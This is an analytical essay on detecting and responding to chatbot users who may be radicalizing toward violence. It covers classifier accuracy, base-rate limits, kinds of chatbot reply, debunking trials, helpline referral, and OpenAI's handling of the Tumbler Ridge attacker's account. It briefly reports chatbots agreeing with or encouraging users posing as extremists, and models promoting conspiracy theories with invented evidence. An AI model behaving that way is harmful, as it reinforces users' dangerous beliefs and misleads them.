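Direct threats are a poor guide to who will become violent, too. Guldimann and Meloy describe a comparison in which 33 attackers were less likely to have threatened their target than 23 people whom the authorities had successfully managed. In *Perseus's Shield*, Hurt (2025) analysed 14 real threats and found more hostility in those whose writers did not go on to commit violence. That sample is too small to prove much, but a company that ranked users by how angry they sounded might put the wrong people at the top.

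### What software can recognise

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as extremist and harmless. It usually gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more extremist texts but also flags more harmless ones.

Classifiers recognise openly terrorist language better than milder extremism. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) reports that one system identified 97 percent of terrorist quotes, but only 81 percent of extremist quotes when separating them from neutral ones. Given a random extremist quote and a random neutral one, the system would score the extremist quote higher 91 percent of the time. Catching every extremist quote would have meant flagging a high proportion of neutral ones. It is therefore harder to detect people early than when their language would already alarm many human readers.

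Accuracy also varies by ideology. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on social media posts that contained political keywords. With the instructions that worked best on far-right posts, GPT-4 caught all 59 extremist far-right posts but wrongly flagged 10 of the 41 harmless ones. With the same instructions, it wrongly flagged none of the 34 harmless far-left posts but missed 20 of the 66 extremist ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a company would need to test them on each ideology separately.

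Dong and colleagues also trained an older kind of model, BERT, on posts they had labelled by hand. When they tested it on far-right posts, about 17 percent of its flags were wrong if it had been trained on other far-right posts, and about 35 percent if it had been trained on far-left posts. Training it on both kinds gave the best results. This is encouraging for companies with varied training data, but less so for anyone trying to detect an attacker whose ideology is new or incoherent.

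Extremists also use coded language that outsiders don't recognise. *IYKYK* (2025) reports that further training on text from extremist forums usually improved detection. The gains were smaller in French, because most of the forum text was in English. A lone user who has never belonged to a forum may not use its slang.

People who label texts disagree about which ones are radical, just as judges of chatbot replies disagree about which ones are harmful. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) examined posts in English, French and Arabic, and found that the models' measured performance depended heavily on how the researchers combined the labels.

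All these studies used posts or quotations rather than private chats. Moore and colleagues used real chatbot logs and had a language model label messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. They compared 20 of its decisions with human judgments. The model had flagged ten messages, eight of them correctly, and missed none. This check was very small, but it suggests that software can often recognise a violent thought in a conversation.

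Recognising a violent thought is far easier than predicting an attack. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020) describes a tool that measures language linked to grievances and can help tell violent texts from non-violent ones. It does not establish whether the tool works on violent texts by people with no violent intent, the texts that would cause a chatbot company the most trouble.

Dangerous and harmless users can send a chatbot identical requests. Suppose a user asks for a speech in which a man explains why the officials who ruined him deserve to die. The user may be a novelist, a researcher building a test for chatbots, or a youth worker preparing to argue with someone who talks this way. He may also be furious about a letter he received that morning and calmer by the next day. Very rarely, he will go on to attack a ministry.

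Earlier messages may help identify a novelist, who will probably have discussed plot and characters. But an attacker can also claim to be writing a novel, and some users start with fiction and gradually come to believe it. Google and Jonathan Gavalas's family disagree about whether he was role-playing. Reviewers who always accept the claim of fiction will miss anyone who uses it as cover, but rejecting it every time will flag thousands of writers.

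*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) points out that harmful conversations often contain no openly toxic language, so a filter that searches for hateful or violent words will miss beliefs that harden gradually.

### What companies do now

Social media companies find much terrorist material by matching it to known examples. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database run by an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. In early 2024 the database held over 2.3 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some 408,000 images, videos and texts. Matching may catch a chatbot user who uploads a known propaganda video, but it can't recognise a new conversation, because there is no earlier copy to match.

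Chatbot companies need classifiers that interpret new text, and people to check what the classifiers flag. Varga describes one such process at OpenAI, based on press reports and on lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. In June 2025, the company's automated systems flagged the future attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning". A safety team reportedly reviewed the conversations, and the company deactivated the account. The user opened a second account and continued. In February 2026, the attacker killed eight people.

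If this version of events is right, the software and the reviewers both detected a danger eight months before the attack. The weak point was the response, since closing an account does little if the same person can open another unnoticed. Whether the company should have told the police depends partly on how many other accounts it had flagged for similar reasons. The flag was a much stronger warning if there were ten others than if there were 100,000.

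Varga proposes that companies follow changes in a user's conversations over weeks and months, such as growing fixation, a narrowing grievance or language that sounds like rehearsal. *Early Detection of Lone-Wolf Radicalization* (Beşgül, 2026) similarly proposes a chatbot that would track a user's mood and how his story develops, and explain any alarm it raised. Following users over time is sensible because several TRAP-18 behaviours are changes that can't be seen in a single message.

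Neither proposal comes with evidence of how well it would work, and Varga has a commercial interest in his. Some of the suggested signs are also very common. Beşgül lists phrases such as "I don't matter" as possible signs of a search for significance, but many unhappy people with no interest in politics write such things.

Kelley and colleagues held workshops with 43 specialists in online safety, including a group that works on violent extremism. The specialists expected generative AI to help attackers first and to improve detection and investigation later. The workshops collected forecasts and did not measure what the tools can do.

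### A calculation for one billion users

The rarity of attackers limits detection more than any weakness in the software does. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack. That number is generous, since the EU's 2025 rate of completed lone attacks would mean about 27 attackers a year among a billion people. A classifier catches 90 percent of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 80 percent of the flagged attackers and 1 percent of the other flagged users.

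| Stage | Future attackers | Other users | Attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 1 million | 0.009% |
| Kept after human review | 72 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |

The last column gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are dangerous. About one flagged user in 11,000 is a future attacker after the first step, and one in 140 after the second. By then the process has missed 28 of the 100 attackers, and anyone who acts on a remaining flag will still be wrong more than 99 times out of 100.

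These two checks are very good. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag an attacker as another user (90 percent divided by 0.1 percent), and the reviewers are 80 times as likely to keep an attacker as another user. Together they multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by 72,000, but those odds started at about one in ten million. A third check would have to multiply them by another 140 to reach an even chance.

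Real checks would probably do worse. In the far-right test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 was only about four times as likely to flag an extremist post as a harmless one. The harmless posts were unusually hard to classify because they contained political keywords, so the figure should be higher for ordinary conversations, though reaching 900 would take a very large improvement. But GPT-4 also had the easier task of recognising extremist writing rather than predicting who would attack. The reviewers read the same words that misled the classifier, so they may repeat some of its mistakes.

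Checking each user repeatedly increases the number of harmless people flagged. In the example, the classifier makes one decision per user. If it instead examined 100 conversations per user in a year and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, about 95 million harmless users would receive at least one flag, assuming independent errors. In practice, the errors would cluster among people who often write about violence, such as crime novelists. Companies therefore need to state whether an error rate refers to messages, conversations or people.

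Reviewing a million flagged users for ten minutes each would occupy about 100 full-time reviewers for a year, which a large company could afford. Deciding what to do about the 10,000 users who remain is much harder, because nearly all of them are harmless and a mistaken response could hurt some of them.

If the classifier wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, flags would be much more useful, but still only about 7 percent of the users left after review would be future attackers. The same would be true if there were 1,000 attackers instead of 100.

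### Looking for people who need help

The result is very different if the company looks for people who need help instead of people who will attack. Suppose one user in 100, or ten million people, is so distressed or so preoccupied with violence that support would be useful. A classifier with the same error rates would find nine million of them and wrongly flag about 990,000 others, so 90 percent of its flags would be correct. Even if a much weaker classifier found only half of these people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, about a third of its flags would be correct.

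The software in this example is the same, but the group it is meant to find is 100,000 times as large, and many of the people who counted as errors before now count as successes. A man who writes every night that he would like to see the ministry burn may well need someone to talk to, even if he never goes near it.

If a company looked for users who need help instead of future attackers, its reviewers would disagree more often about who belongs in the group, because "needs help" is vaguer than "carried out an attack". Some attackers may show no distress at all. The company could also help millions of people without preventing a single attack, or prevent one without ever finding out. But grievance, despair and talk of having no choice, which show up well in chats, are much better evidence that someone is struggling than that he is about to kill.

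*Artificial intelligence for intelligence analysis* argues against using AI to profile individuals automatically, because profiling has a poor record in efforts to prevent extremism. It argues that researchers should instead use AI to test theories about radicalization and evaluate limited interventions.

### Whether chatbot use is invisible

Varga argues that counter-terrorism agencies can't monitor chatbot conversations with any of their usual methods because the conversations are private. He also suggests that someone who radicalizes through a chatbot shows few outward signs until very late.

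Chatbot companies have a better record of what a user said than investigators have ever had, because a chat log gives the exact words and the time, while a friend may only half remember a remark months later. Varga acknowledges that the data exist on the companies' servers. His argument is therefore correct about the agencies, but it does not show that nobody can see these conversations.

His point about outward signs is harder to assess because the leakage studies described here cover cases from 1978 to 2019, before most people used chatbots. If attackers now confide in chatbots instead of people, leakage to friends and relatives should be falling, and researchers could check this by coding recent cases in the same way. Chail fits the pattern, since he apparently told no person about his plan until it was almost too late, but one case can't establish a trend.

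Knowing about a dangerous person also does not guarantee that the authorities will prevent an attack. Schuurman and colleagues found that, while preparing, 27 percent of lone attackers were already suspected of involvement in terrorism and 49 percent had some contact with the authorities. Nearly three quarters of the people in the study went on to carry out an attack. The authorities often had the person's name but could not distinguish someone about to act from the many others on their lists. Giving them access to chat logs would add many more names to those lists.

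The companies' records have gaps as well. A user may spread his conversations over several services or open a new account after a ban. Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no record with any company. A company may have every word a man typed about the ministry and still not know that he has lost his job, has a conviction for assault or bought a knife last week. The police may know all of this without having seen the conversation.

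## Ways for a chatbot to respond to a radicalizing user

A company that can't tell which of its angry users are dangerous still has to decide what its chatbot should say to all of them. A sensible reply does little harm if the user isn't dangerous, so a company can give it to far more people than it could ban or report. Researchers have run several large experiments on chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, but they have much less evidence on how refusals and referrals affect people with extremist views.

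### Six kinds of reply

| Reply | When it suits | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user wants practical help with violence | His reasons for wanting it go unanswered | He rewords the request or takes the refusal as proof that the company is against him |
| Change the subject | He made a passing remark and has moved on | He takes the lack of an objection as agreement | He repeats the claim a few messages later, more confidently |
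| Acknowledge the feeling but dispute the claim | He has a personal grievance that may be partly justified | Sympathy for his loss turns into agreement with his accusation | He says that even the chatbot agrees with him |
| Argue with evidence | He believes something false and can say why | The evidence is wrong, or his belief doesn't depend on it | He drops each reason in turn but keeps the conclusion |
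| Point to a human service | He is distressed or talks about violence | The service is closed, unsuitable or unwelcome | He declines, and the chatbot never mentions it again |
| End the conversation | He keeps asking for practical help after several refusals | Nobody is left to respond to him | He opens a new account or goes to another service, where the company can't see him |

Much of this table is based on reasoning rather than trials. A chatbot can combine several of these replies in one message. For example, it could refuse to find an official's home address and then ask what has happened to make the user want it.

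Chatbots seldom withdrew when Dukić and colleagues tested them with analysts posing as extremist users. In 1,800 replies, they declined to discuss the topic further 34 times and ended the conversation once. They avoided the point in another 109 replies, 39 of which came from Meta's chatbot, where this was the most common kind of response.

Of the 434 sympathetic replies, about 310 also challenged the user or offered counterarguments, while about 100 agreed with him or encouraged him, based on the study's percentages. So sympathy alone is a poor sign that a chatbot has taken the user's side.

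Of the 662 replies that challenged the user most thoroughly, 40 also accepted some of his framing without question. A reviewer who checks only for objections would pass all 40, but a user looking for agreement might remember only the part he liked.

### One grievance and three replies

Suppose the man who believes a ministry ruined him writes: "They stopped my payments on purpose to finish me off. Somebody should make the people in that building pay." A chatbot might give him any of these replies.

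- **Refusal:** "I can't help with anything that involves harming people."
- **Acknowledging and disputing:** "Losing that money when your rent was due must have been frightening, and the decision may have been wrong. But nothing you've told me shows that anyone set out to destroy you. The letter you described says a form was missing, and you can appeal against that. Hurting the staff would be wrong, whatever they decided. When you say somebody should make them pay, are you thinking of doing something yourself?"
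- **Referral:** "You sound worn out, and I'm worried by what you said about making them pay. I'd like you to talk to a person about this today. I can find a crisis line that's open now and an adviser who handles benefit appeals. Which would you like first?"

When the chatbot refuses, it turns down a request he hasn't made. He may conclude that he can't even complain without someone treating him as a criminal, and the company learns nothing more about what he meant. If he had asked how to get into the building unseen, the chatbot would have to refuse.

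The second reply separates his real loss from his theory about it, which may be false. It also includes a question about his intentions, because "No, I'm just furious" and "I've been thinking about it" call for very different responses. A chatbot that changes the subject will get neither answer. The reply does not assure him that the ministry behaved properly, because the chatbot cannot know whether it did.

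The referral is probably best if he seems desperate or says he has been thinking of violence. It offers help with both his appeal and his distress, since a man whose main problem is rent may see little point in calling a crisis line. It works only if those services exist where he lives.

### Trials of chatbots that argue with evidence

The main experiments all use roughly the same method. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and explain why. A language model condenses this into one statement, which participants rate from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. A control group discusses something unrelated.

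This research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Its two experiments lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least two months.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 American adults to find out why this works. In the first of two experiments, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

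| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 points |
| Told the chatbot to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Told the chatbot to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Told participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

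Only the version without evidence was clearly worse than the standard conversation. In that version the chatbot relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. This suggests that warmth does little to change a belief unless the chatbot also gives reasons. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so a debate might still be somewhat less effective than a friendly conversation.

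In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 in the control group. A chatbot may therefore have some effect on a user who reads one reply and leaves. But only 23 percent of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after a full conversation.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested beliefs much closer to extremism. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points, or 16 percent, compared with a control conversation. It did not significantly change how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view,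 favourability rose by 7.3 points.

About 49 percent of the effect on belief remained when Rabb and colleagues asked participants again five to six weeks later. Average belief among the people who had talked to Claude fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and then rose only to 70.3, so they kept most of their change. The effect shrank mainly because belief in the control group had fallen in the meantime.

Unlike these theories, a grievance against a ministry has no published rebuttal. The closest test is in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments run within days of two attacks, when facts were still scarce. Conversations about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 lowered belief by 7.0 points among 472 people who held conspiratorial views about it. After the assassination of Charlie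 Kirk in September 2025, the effect was 7.5 points among 1,042 people.

These effects are a little over half the size of those for older theories. Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on questions and calls for caution. A chatbot could do the same with the user's claim that the ministry acted deliberately, for example by asking what he would expect to see if the decision had been an ordinary mistake. But people may give up a week-old theory about a politician more easily than their explanation of what ruined them.

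### Whether argument backfires

On average, believers in these trials became less convinced when contradicted, although many people expect contradiction to strengthen belief. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most certain. Among those who called the theory very or extremely important to them, it fell by 8.0 points across the versions that used evidence. In the second experiment, people whose friends and relatives mostly shared the belief still became 7.3 points less convinced than a control group.

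Distrust of AI made less difference than one might expect. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and estimated an effect of 10.7 points for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below the mean.

But the effect was smaller for participants who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak, and for the quarter of Rabb and colleagues' participants with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs. Committed extremists probably belong to both groups, since many have spent years learning how to answer critics. Some participants may also have become more extreme, because the average would still improve if argument calmed 99 people and enraged one. That possibility would matter to a company worried about rare attacks.

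A chatbot can also argue badly. Models have promoted conspiracy theories with invented evidence when researchers told them to. A chatbot that makes a factual mistake while arguing against a conspiracy theory gives the user a good reason to distrust it. A chatbot without reliable evidence would do better to say so than to bluff.

### Whether refusal makes people feel persecuted

A man who thinks powerful institutions are silencing him could plausibly see a refusal from a large technology company as further silencing, though the nearest experimental evidence gives this little support. Rabb and colleagues told one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving counterarguments. Their belief fell slightly, by about 4 points compared with the control group. The conversation with evidence lowered belief by a further 9.3 points.

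On average, a bare label didn't entrench the belief, although it was much less effective than an argument. But the label is an imperfect proxy for a refusal. The participants had not asked for anything, nobody cut them off, and the researchers measured belief in the theory rather than anger or a sense of persecution. The participants were also completing a survey, so they had no reason to look for a more agreeable chatbot.

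Losing contact with the user may be the more serious drawback. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) quotes Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker whose company connects chatbot users with helplines. He says that when a chatbot ends a conversation after someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened" and the person may still have no support. Reuters also cites a 2025 New York University study, which found that militant sympathizers moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms tightened moderation under police pressure.

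Taylor sells an alternative to shutting conversations down, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument also applies much more to ending a conversation than to refusing a single request, because a chatbot can decline to help with an attack and keep talking about why the user wants to carry one out.

### From paid volunteers to committed extremists

Most participants in the debunking trials were paid and agreed to talk to a chatbot about their beliefs. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested less willing people without paying them. With the help of moderators from seven large Reddit communities, they wrote to users who had recently had a comment removed for insults, threats or other toxic language. About 12 percent agreed to take part, giving a sample of 893. Some were randomly assigned to a control group that had no conversation.

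The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, but many participants engaged seriously and some expressed remorse. The first chatbots asked about the removed comment, and many users found them condescending. Later ones were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general. Hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent of conversations, and signs of self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 percent. The softer tone probably helped, but the invitation had also changed, and the share of people who accepted it fell from 20 to 9 percent, so the later group may have been easier to talk to.

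In a trial by Foote and colleagues, none of the chatbots produced a significant change in users' toxic behaviour on Reddit over the following month. People who had been more hostile beforehand were also less likely to have a good conversation. The early participants talked to GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and being rude on Reddit is not extremism. But few trials measure what people do rather than what they say they believe, and this one gives reason to doubt that a thoughtful conversation leads to better behaviour.

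The evidence on violence is even thinner. In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found that support for political violence averaged 12.1 after the debunking conversation and 12.0 in the control group. Support started so low that it had little room to fall. To test whether such conversations reduce support for violence, researchers would need to recruit people who already approve of it.

ISD's Counter Conversations pilot tried to use methods from face-to-face work on Facebook, contacting both Islamists and people on the extreme right. Davey and colleagues reported eight possible successes among 569 people, or 1.4 percent. Without a similar group whom nobody contacted, it is impossible to know whether those eight would have changed anyway. An earlier ISD pilot, described in *One2One* (2016), was also meant to test whether direct contact was workable.

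A success rate of 1.4 percent might still be worthwhile for a chatbot, which can talk to a great many people cheaply. Unlike former extremists, it can't speak from experience about leaving a movement. But the user has already started the conversation, so nobody has to persuade him to accept a message from a stranger. He can still leave as soon as the chatbot disagrees with him, and people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them.

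### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method uses targeted advertising to reach people while they are looking for extremist material (Radicalisation Awareness Network, *The Redirect Method*, 2023). Someone who searches for propaganda sees an advertisement among the results, and clicking on it leads to videos or other material that offers an alternative view. The advertisement doesn't state that it is meant to change the person's mind, and the search results remain available.

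Evaluations have mostly measured how many people the advertisements reach. Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped develop the method, reported that its first pilot, aimed at people drawn to the Islamic State, reached about 320,000 people in eight weeks. In a 2018 evaluation for the research organisation RAND, Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein found that advertisements could bring people who searched for violent extremist content to videos opposing it. Their main recommendation, as summarized in Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?*, is to judge such campaigns by clear changes in beliefs or behaviour.

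That standard is much harder to meet. The 320,000 people must have included students, journalists and others with no sympathy for the Islamic State, and a real sympathizer may have watched a video for two minutes and then returned to his search. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* presents a later American project, run by the Anti-Defamation League and the company Moonshot, as evidence that targeted advertising can undermine white supremacism and Islamist extremism. Supporting that claim would require evidence that viewers' beliefs or behaviour changed.

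*New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes a study in which Facebook and its partners tested how counterspeech affected an audience engaging with Islamist terrorist content. They used A/B testing, which compares people who see some material with similar people who don't. A chatbot company could run the same kind of test by randomly varying how its chatbot answers a grievance and comparing what users write over the following weeks. Every version of the answer would have to meet a minimum standard of safety.

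A redirecting advertisement is also a single contact. According to an article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the effect of a first contact usually fades unless someone builds a lasting relationship with the person. A chatbot can keep talking to the user for months, but this might only make an isolated man more reliant on it. If the aim is for him to have people in his life who will object to violence, the chatbot has to help him find them.

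### Referral to a human service

Chatbots already refer users to helplines for other problems. Taylor's company, ThroughLine, keeps a regularly checked list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to refer users who need help with self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. When a chatbot detects a possible crisis, ThroughLine matches the user with a nearby service.

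In April 2026, Reuters reported that ThroughLine was developing a similar tool for violent extremism and was discussing it with the Christchurch Call. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. It was in testing, with no release date, and the company had not decided how to follow up on users or whether it would ever alert the authorities. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the idea but said its success might depend on the follow-up and the quality of the services. No published trial seems to have tested whether such referrals make people less likely to use violence.

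Services for this purpose also have to exist. A suicide line volunteer may be skilled at helping people in despair but not know how to respond to someone plotting against a government office. Even so, an ordinary crisis line may be better than nothing, particularly for users like Jaswant Singh Chail, who was suicidal as well as violent. ASIS International reports that in the *Killer Apps* tests, which included users hinting at attacks, Claude often added suicide prevention or crisis helpline details when it refused to help.

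Referrals also create work for helplines. Suppose one in ten of ten million troubled users accepted a referral over a year, spread evenly over ThroughLine's 1,600 helplines. Each line would get about 625 extra contacts, or nearly two a day. In practice, some lines would get more than others, and some contacts would take a long time. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) describes an Irish messaging service that is receiving more young people from chatbots. These young people arrive in greater distress and take longer to calm down, and staff call the emergency services when they can't manage the situation themselves. Chatbots may be referring the right people, or they may be referring them too late. Either way, a company that refers users in large numbers should help pay for the staff who answer.

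Many users will decline a referral to outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines this with simulated suicidal users, using 150 conversations per chatbot across three levels of severity. The researchers looked at, among other things, whether a chatbot gave up on the referral after a refusal and whether it offered itself as a substitute for outside help. Both would be serious failures with an isolated extremist, and the second would strengthen the closed loop between user and chatbot that the referral was meant to break.

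If a user refuses a suggestion to seek help, the chatbot can ask why. He may be afraid that the helpline will call the police, or have had a bad experience with a counsellor. The chatbot can then suggest someone else, such as a doctor, a lawyer who could take on his appeal, or a relative he still trusts. In the tests by Dukić and colleagues, Claude's de-escalating replies included advice to turn to a trusted relative. For the man with the grievance, that might be his sister. The chatbot should repeat the suggestion if he brings up violence again, but including a phone number in every message would probably drive him away.

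## When to report a user to the police

Some users will keep talking about violence no matter how the chatbot replies, and the company's staff then have to decide whether to tell the police. The best-known such decision came before a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Nobody has established that the attacker had a political motive, so the case is mainly evidence about reporting rather than radicalization.

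### What OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to the future attacker. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company told a Canadian station, 1130 NewsRadio, that its threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

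OpenAI staff apparently disagreed about whether to report the user. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson has sued OpenAI over another death, so it has an interest in this account. OpenAI has confirmed only part of it, including that staff considered a referral, according to CP24 (2026).

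On 10 February 2026 the attacker, by then 18, killed eight people and, according to The Standard, injured 27. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The Associated Press reported that the attacker had continued to talk to ChatGPT in the lead-up to the shooting. The ban therefore left OpenAI unaware of what a user it already considered dangerous enough to exclude was doing, and nobody outside the company knew there was a reason to worry.

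### What the lawsuits claim

OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged, reviewed and banned the attacker's account, that it did not report the attacker to the police, and that the attacker had a second account. In one of the lawsuits, the family of a child whom the attacker critically wounded claims that OpenAI had "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning of a mass casualty event", according to Security Management. If that is true, it is hard to see how reviewers could have found no credible planning. The chat log would probably show whether it is true, but the log is not public.

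Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting announced 30 more lawsuits in September 2026. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says OpenAI is to blame for them because it walked away from mediation. The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September. It wants damages and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, according to IBTimes UK's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI, Claims It Failed to Alert Police* (2026).

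British Columbia says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But its attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so the province apparently made this claim without reading the full conversations.

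A call to the police might have prevented the shooting. It could have led to a police visit or a psychiatric assessment, and eight months was long enough for either. But it might also have changed nothing. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had already been to the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and Schuurman and colleagues found that about half of lone attackers had some contact with the authorities while preparing.

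### Three possible thresholds

A company could choose among at least three thresholds for calling the police. The middle column of the table shows how each would apply to the man who believes a ministry ruined him.

| Threshold | What the man might write | Likely result in the Tumbler Ridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent and credible plan | He is going to the ministry on Thursday to stab the official who handled his case | No report, which is what happened |
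| Credible threat without a date | He is going to kill that official one day, and has found out where she parks | Probably a report |
| Worrying pattern | He returns to the idea of violence every night for weeks but never says he will do it | Almost certainly a report |

The imminence requirement was the weak point of OpenAI's test. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so on an ordinary reading it wasn't imminent in June 2025, however serious the attacker may already have been. Lone attackers rarely act on impulse, so a company that waits until they have set a date will miss many of them when there is most time to intervene. The test would have worked better for Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his Replika companion about his assassination plan eight days before he went to Windsor.

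Without the requirement of a date, whether the account met the threshold would have depended on what the attacker wrote, because people can describe violent scenes at length without threatening anyone. The lowest threshold would have caught the account almost by definition, since OpenAI thought it bad enough to ban. But that threshold might also catch most other accounts that OpenAI bans for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no number for these accounts in its latest update.

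Reviewers can calculate how likely an attack must be to justify a report. Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *q* the chance that a police visit would stop it, and *L* the number of mistaken visits that would be as bad as one attack. Reporting is worthwhile when *p* / (1 − *p*) is greater than 1 / (*qL*). If *q* is one in four and *L* is 10,000, the odds of an attack must be better than 1 to 2,500. In the earlier example of a billion users, about one in 140 of those left after human review was a future attacker, so the company ought to report all 10,000 or so of them. But if a mistaken visit does 20 times as much harm, *L* falls to 500, the odds must be better than 1 to 125, and the company ought to report none of them.

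These weights are invented, and people will disagree about them. But the calculation shows that reviewers can think a user is probably harmless and still be right to call the police, and that the right threshold depends on how the police respond. A company can justify many more reports to a force that sends a trained officer for a quiet talk than to one that sends an armed team.

Of the three thresholds for calling the police, a credible threat, even without a date, seems the best. Someone who seriously threatens to kill an official is a matter for the police even if he hasn't chosen a day. A worrying pattern by itself is a better reason to offer help and check the account again a few weeks later than to call the police. The company can't do that if it has banned the user and failed to notice his next account.

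### How OpenAI's rules have changed

In 2025, OpenAI's stated policy was that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the company had since consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria more flexible. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered the account today.

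According to O'Leary, the consultation began "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably predates the shooting. She doesn't mention OpenAI reviewing accounts it had banned under the earlier, stricter criteria. If staff had reviewed them as soon as the new criteria were ready, they might have reported the attacker in time. Any company that lowers its reporting threshold should review its past bans, or at least the most serious recent ones.

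OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process.

1. Automated tools look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Investigators examine a small number of cases in depth and assess the risk against structured criteria.
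4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The policy now commits OpenAI to notifying the police, whereas the earlier wording was that it "may" notify them. The risk must still be imminent. Since OpenAI also says it would report someone whose attack was eight months away, its staff must be interpreting "imminent" loosely. Outsiders can't tell how loosely because the post doesn't include the structured criteria.

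In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on seriously harming someone. If this happens repeatedly, the company may pause the account. These measures could repeat the main failing of the Tumbler Ridge ban, because they cut off the user's access without involving anyone else.

OpenAI's alerts to parents address that problem for some teenagers. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, but only if the parent had already linked accounts with the teenager. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 18 at the time of the shooting and may have been 17 at the time of the ban.

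### How often companies call the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate it would make about 800 a year, or one for every 1.5 million weekly users. The company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

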